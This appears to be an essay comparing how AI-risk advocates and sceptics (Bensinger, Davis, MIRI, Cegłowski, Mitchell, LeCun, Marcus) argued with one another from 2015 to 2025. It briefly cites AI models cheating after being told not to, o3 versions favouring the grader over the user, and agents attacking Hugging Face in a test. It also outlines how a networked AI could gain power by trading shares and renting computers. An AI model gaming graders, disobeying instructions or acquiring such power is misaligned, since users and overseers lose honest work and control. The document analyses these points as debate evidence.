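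Bensinger did answer the elephant example. He argued that machines could have advantages, such as speed, much larger than any difference between animals' brains. Davis had written that greater speed only saves time, but Bensinger replied that a machine thinking a million times faster than a person could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour.

That figure applies only if thinking is all that progress requires. Suppose a research project takes a person 265 days of thought and 100 days of waiting for experiments to finish. A millionfold speedup would cut the thinking to 23 seconds, but the experiments would still take 100 days, so the machine would finish less than four times as fast. Bensinger acknowledged in a note that a machine that needed a new particle accelerator might have to wait for someone to build it.

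On ethics, Bensinger repeated the argument of his genie post, that understanding human morality would not make an AI moral. Davis had said in his review that engineers could instruct a machine to follow the morality it understood, and he had not denied Bensinger's point. Bensinger's better reply, again about timing, was that programmers would have to define terms such as "preference" themselves before the machine was clever, and afterwards would already need a way to make it obey. People can now type Davis's instruction into a language model in plain English, which removes much of the difficulty of defining terms. But models have cheated after researchers told them not to, which shows that the difficulty of making them obey remains.

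Davis had a chance to respond in August 2019, when Robert Long interviewed him for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. Davis said that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019, however much the genius knew. Long mentioned that someone answering Davis's review had argued that a modern person could gain a lot of power in ancient Rome just by knowing things the Romans did not. "I missed that, or I forgot that or something," Davis said. Long had remembered a weaker version of the argument, as noted in a footnote to the transcript. Bensinger's time traveller could also take back any modern technology he wanted.

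In the same interview, Davis said that an AI with common sense would realise there was no point in turning the world into paper clips. This is closer to the claim Bensinger had answered than anything in the original review, but Davis still did not explain why a machine would stop because it knew people would object. He still believed that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and to some extent Russell, thought a machine smart enough would "get to be God", although Bensinger had said that a dangerous AI need not be all-powerful. Davis admitted that he had not followed the work of DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety teams very closely.

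Davis put the chance of autonomous AI becoming one of humanity's major problems within 200 years at less than one in a hundred. He said he would worry more if machines made startling progress in understanding, such as a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. He would also worry more if some types of AI turned out to pursue their own purposes inherently. Language models have since made a great deal of progress on the first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence on the second, but one badly designed test cannot show that the behaviour is inherent.

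### MIRI and the web developer

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski began his Zagreb talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) by setting out six premises behind Bostrom's argument. They included the claims that human intelligence is not a natural limit and that a machine able to improve itself could do so very quickly. He illustrated the result with a robot that becomes so good at telling jokes that humanity dies laughing, and admitted that this was a caricature. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) praised him for laying out Bostrom's full argument and corrected only minor points.

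MIRI then paraphrased 22 of Cegłowski's objections and answered each, conceding a good deal in some of its answers. He had asked how people who cannot even build a secure webcam could write a flawless moral code for a machine that keeps redesigning itself. MIRI agreed that this was a good reason not to try writing one. It preferred to give early systems limited tasks and to make them tolerate their designers' errors.

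MIRI's response to Cegłowski's conclusion, the part closest to the "too stupid" claim, was weaker. He said the pressing questions were how people could use machine learning to exploit one another, and how they might "through carelessness introduce immoral behavior into automated systems". MIRI summarised his main concern as the misuse of AI, which left out carelessness. He also warned that people who think AI comes from ever more data will want to record everything, including conversations at home. MIRI replied that this "seems unrelated to AI alignment". That was true, but Cegłowski was complaining about surveillance and hadn't said it made alignment harder.

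MIRI's reply ends with a list of five beliefs and says that giving up any one of them would make its author much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Three of them are that a machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence, that companies have strong incentives to build autonomous agents, and that a general problem solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it. Mitchell in effect denied the last of these three in her 2019 article, so MIRI had identified the main disagreement between her and the advocates almost three years before she wrote it.

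MIRI also answered other sceptics directly. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes Chollet, an AI researcher, passage by passage. When he mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural powers over the environment, MIRI replied that this was a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. Quoting an opponent at such length makes misrepresentation much harder, but this exchange was about how fast AI might improve itself and did not address the dangers of unreliable machines.

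### Four exchanges compared

| Exchange | Quoted accurately? | Restated fairly? | Addressed the best evidence? | Conceded what was right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's debate chapter | Partly. He names Ng and Kelly, but readers cannot check five remarks whose authors he leaves out. | Partly. He explains several denials of the risk, but not the case for putting other dangers first. | No. He does not discuss why researchers were struggling to make their systems work. | Yes. He agrees that superintelligence still needs several breakthroughs. |
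| Alexander on Chiang | Yes. Chiang did deny that the fear of AI reflected a real threat. | Partly. He treated this denial as the main point of an essay about capitalism. | No. He left Chiang's doubts about the meaning of "superintelligence" to his commenters. | Yes. He agreed that companies resemble the machines he feared. |
| Mitchell on Russell | Yes. The climate machine was Russell's own example. | No. She described a machine that fails to see what people want, but Russell's could see it and pursue something else. | Partly. She questioned whether designers could insert a goal, but relied on evidence about humans. | Partly. She admitted that she had no proof, and accepted a subtler version of his argument only in 2021. |
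| The Facebook debate | Yes. The participants were replying to one another's comments. | Partly. Only Bengio restated both sides. | Partly. LeCun proposed safeguards, but neither he nor Russell estimated how often they would fail. | Partly. LeCun agreed that people must be able to update objectives, while Russell mostly defended his model. |

These writers were better at quoting their opponents than at restating what the opponents meant. The exception was Bengio, who turned an exchange of insults into a question that both LeCun and Russell could accept and explained their disagreement without making either man look foolish.

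He was well placed to summarize the debate fairly because he took Russell's argument seriously but thought the problem might well be solvable. However, a fair summary could not settle how likely a machine was to seek power, a question Turner thought the debaters should have discussed.

### What neither side answered

The advocates never properly addressed overtrust as a cause of harm in its own right. Bundy's example of the Strategic Defense Initiative implied that people should keep certain equipment out of machines' control, however clever the machines are and whatever their goals. Davis turned this into a recommendation that the power grid and nuclear weapons stay under conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand very well. He did not object even to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. Bensinger's reply discusses neither proposal.

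MIRI's reply to Cegłowski contained the beginnings of an answer. Cegłowski had argued that Stephen Hawking could not use his intelligence to get a cat into its carrier, and that an AI stuck on a server would have similar trouble with people. MIRI answered that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, hire staff and rent more computers. If so, a very capable machine could gain authority that nobody had knowingly given it, and keeping it away from the power grid might not be enough.

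This would have been a good reply to Bundy and Davis, but it applies only to machines capable enough to do such things. With weaker machines, the harm still depends on what people connect them to. Amodei and colleagues had treated unreliable learning as a serious research problem, but even when a system is made more reliable, a hospital or an army still has to decide how much to rely on it.

The advocates also had no good answer to the objection that their concern distracted people from other dangers. MIRI called this fear "misplaced", arguing that interest in one danger would probably draw interest to related ones, but it gave no evidence. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi later supported MIRI's claim for public opinion, but Cegłowski was worried about the people in charge. He imagined the physicists of 1945 becoming so absorbed in whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere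 that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons.

The main argument the critics left unanswered was that a capable system could understand what people want and still not act on it. Bensinger raised this with Davis in 2015, but Davis did not answer it in 2019. Mitchell's article that year did not address it either, and her later reasons for rejecting the orthogonality thesis came from how humans develop. A full answer would have to explain why a machine that understood people's aims would adopt them.

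### The 2023 Munk debate

In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated Mitchell and LeCun on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio, who had restated both sides' arguments in 2019, now argued that it does. The fullest analysis of the debate is *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* by von Wendt (2023), who supported Bengio's side and described himself as "heavily biased".

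Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent agreed. The voting system seems to have broken down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and von Wendt did not know how many people had responded. The three-point drop is therefore poor evidence that either side won.

Von Wendt's summary suggests the two sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed with each other about as much as Domingos and Mitchell had. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible but that people would not build an unsafe one. Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future and said that discussing it distracted from real risks. She also argued that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to understand what people really wanted.

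A reader of the analysis noticed that this gave Bengio and Tegmark an obvious opening to reply that the machine would understand and not care, but they did not use it. The same reader thought they had missed their chance to explain why the charge of distraction was wrong. By this account, the main arguments left unanswered in 2019 went unanswered again, and this time the advocates did not put their best argument to Mitchell.

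People were also misrepresented in the discussion afterwards. Von Wendt wrote that neither LeCun nor Mitchell seemed very familiar with instrumental goals or the orthogonality thesis. They may have given that impression on stage, but LeCun had argued with Russell about instrumental goals in 2019, and Mitchell had discussed the thesis with Harris. Von Wendt also misreported his own side when he gave Bengio's estimate of the existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

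One reader commented that the orthogonality thesis was true but should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. LeCun could also accept the thesis and still expect engineers to give machines good goals without much trouble. This defends the sceptics better than denying the thesis does, and it returns the debate to how often engineers would fail.

### Where Marcus and Mitchell went next

Marcus has moved furthest. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that "you don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems". He was worried about what he called MAI risk, the risk from unreliable "mediocre AI" that companies nonetheless deploy widely and connect to the world. He was not immediately worried about superintelligent machines beyond human control.

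This is the "too stupid" claim with its first two parts intact. He had softened the third from saying that nobody should think about the danger to saying that it is not immediate. That June he told an interviewer, in a piece carried by the Taipei Times (2023), that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough. He worried more generally that people were building AI systems they could not control very well. Russell could have said the same, but he would have gone on to explain how poor control might lead to extinction.

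By 2025 Marcus had conceded more. He reviewed a book by Yudkowsky and Soares in the *Times Literary Supplement* that argued superintelligent AI would kill everyone. According to *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies*, he called the book deeply flawed but agreed that people should not ignore the possibility of AI going rogue, and that nobody yet knew how to make machines reliably act in line with human interests. He summarized his view in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." This position easily passes the fourth part of the test, and it is hard to reconcile with his and Davis's earlier comparison to fourteenth-century traffic accidents.

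Mitchell has changed less. In The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she objected to columns in which Friedman warned that superintelligence was approaching. He had cited reports of AI teaching itself new languages and chatbots pursuing hidden agendas. Mitchell said such stories had been debunked and that the models' training data could explain them.

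She may be right about Friedman's examples, and Friedman, a newspaper columnist relying on a friend's remarks, was not the advocates' strongest representative. But Russell's argument did not require anything mysterious to happen inside a machine, and a behaviour can be harmful even if its source is found in training. The boat circled the lagoon because of how OpenAI trained it, and versions of o3 learned to favour the grader over the user for the same reason.

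Some AI-risk advocates have accepted part of the critics' view. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide AI risks will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and "mediocre everywhere else". Bundy described AI similarly in 2017, though he did not think such machines threatened humanity as a whole.
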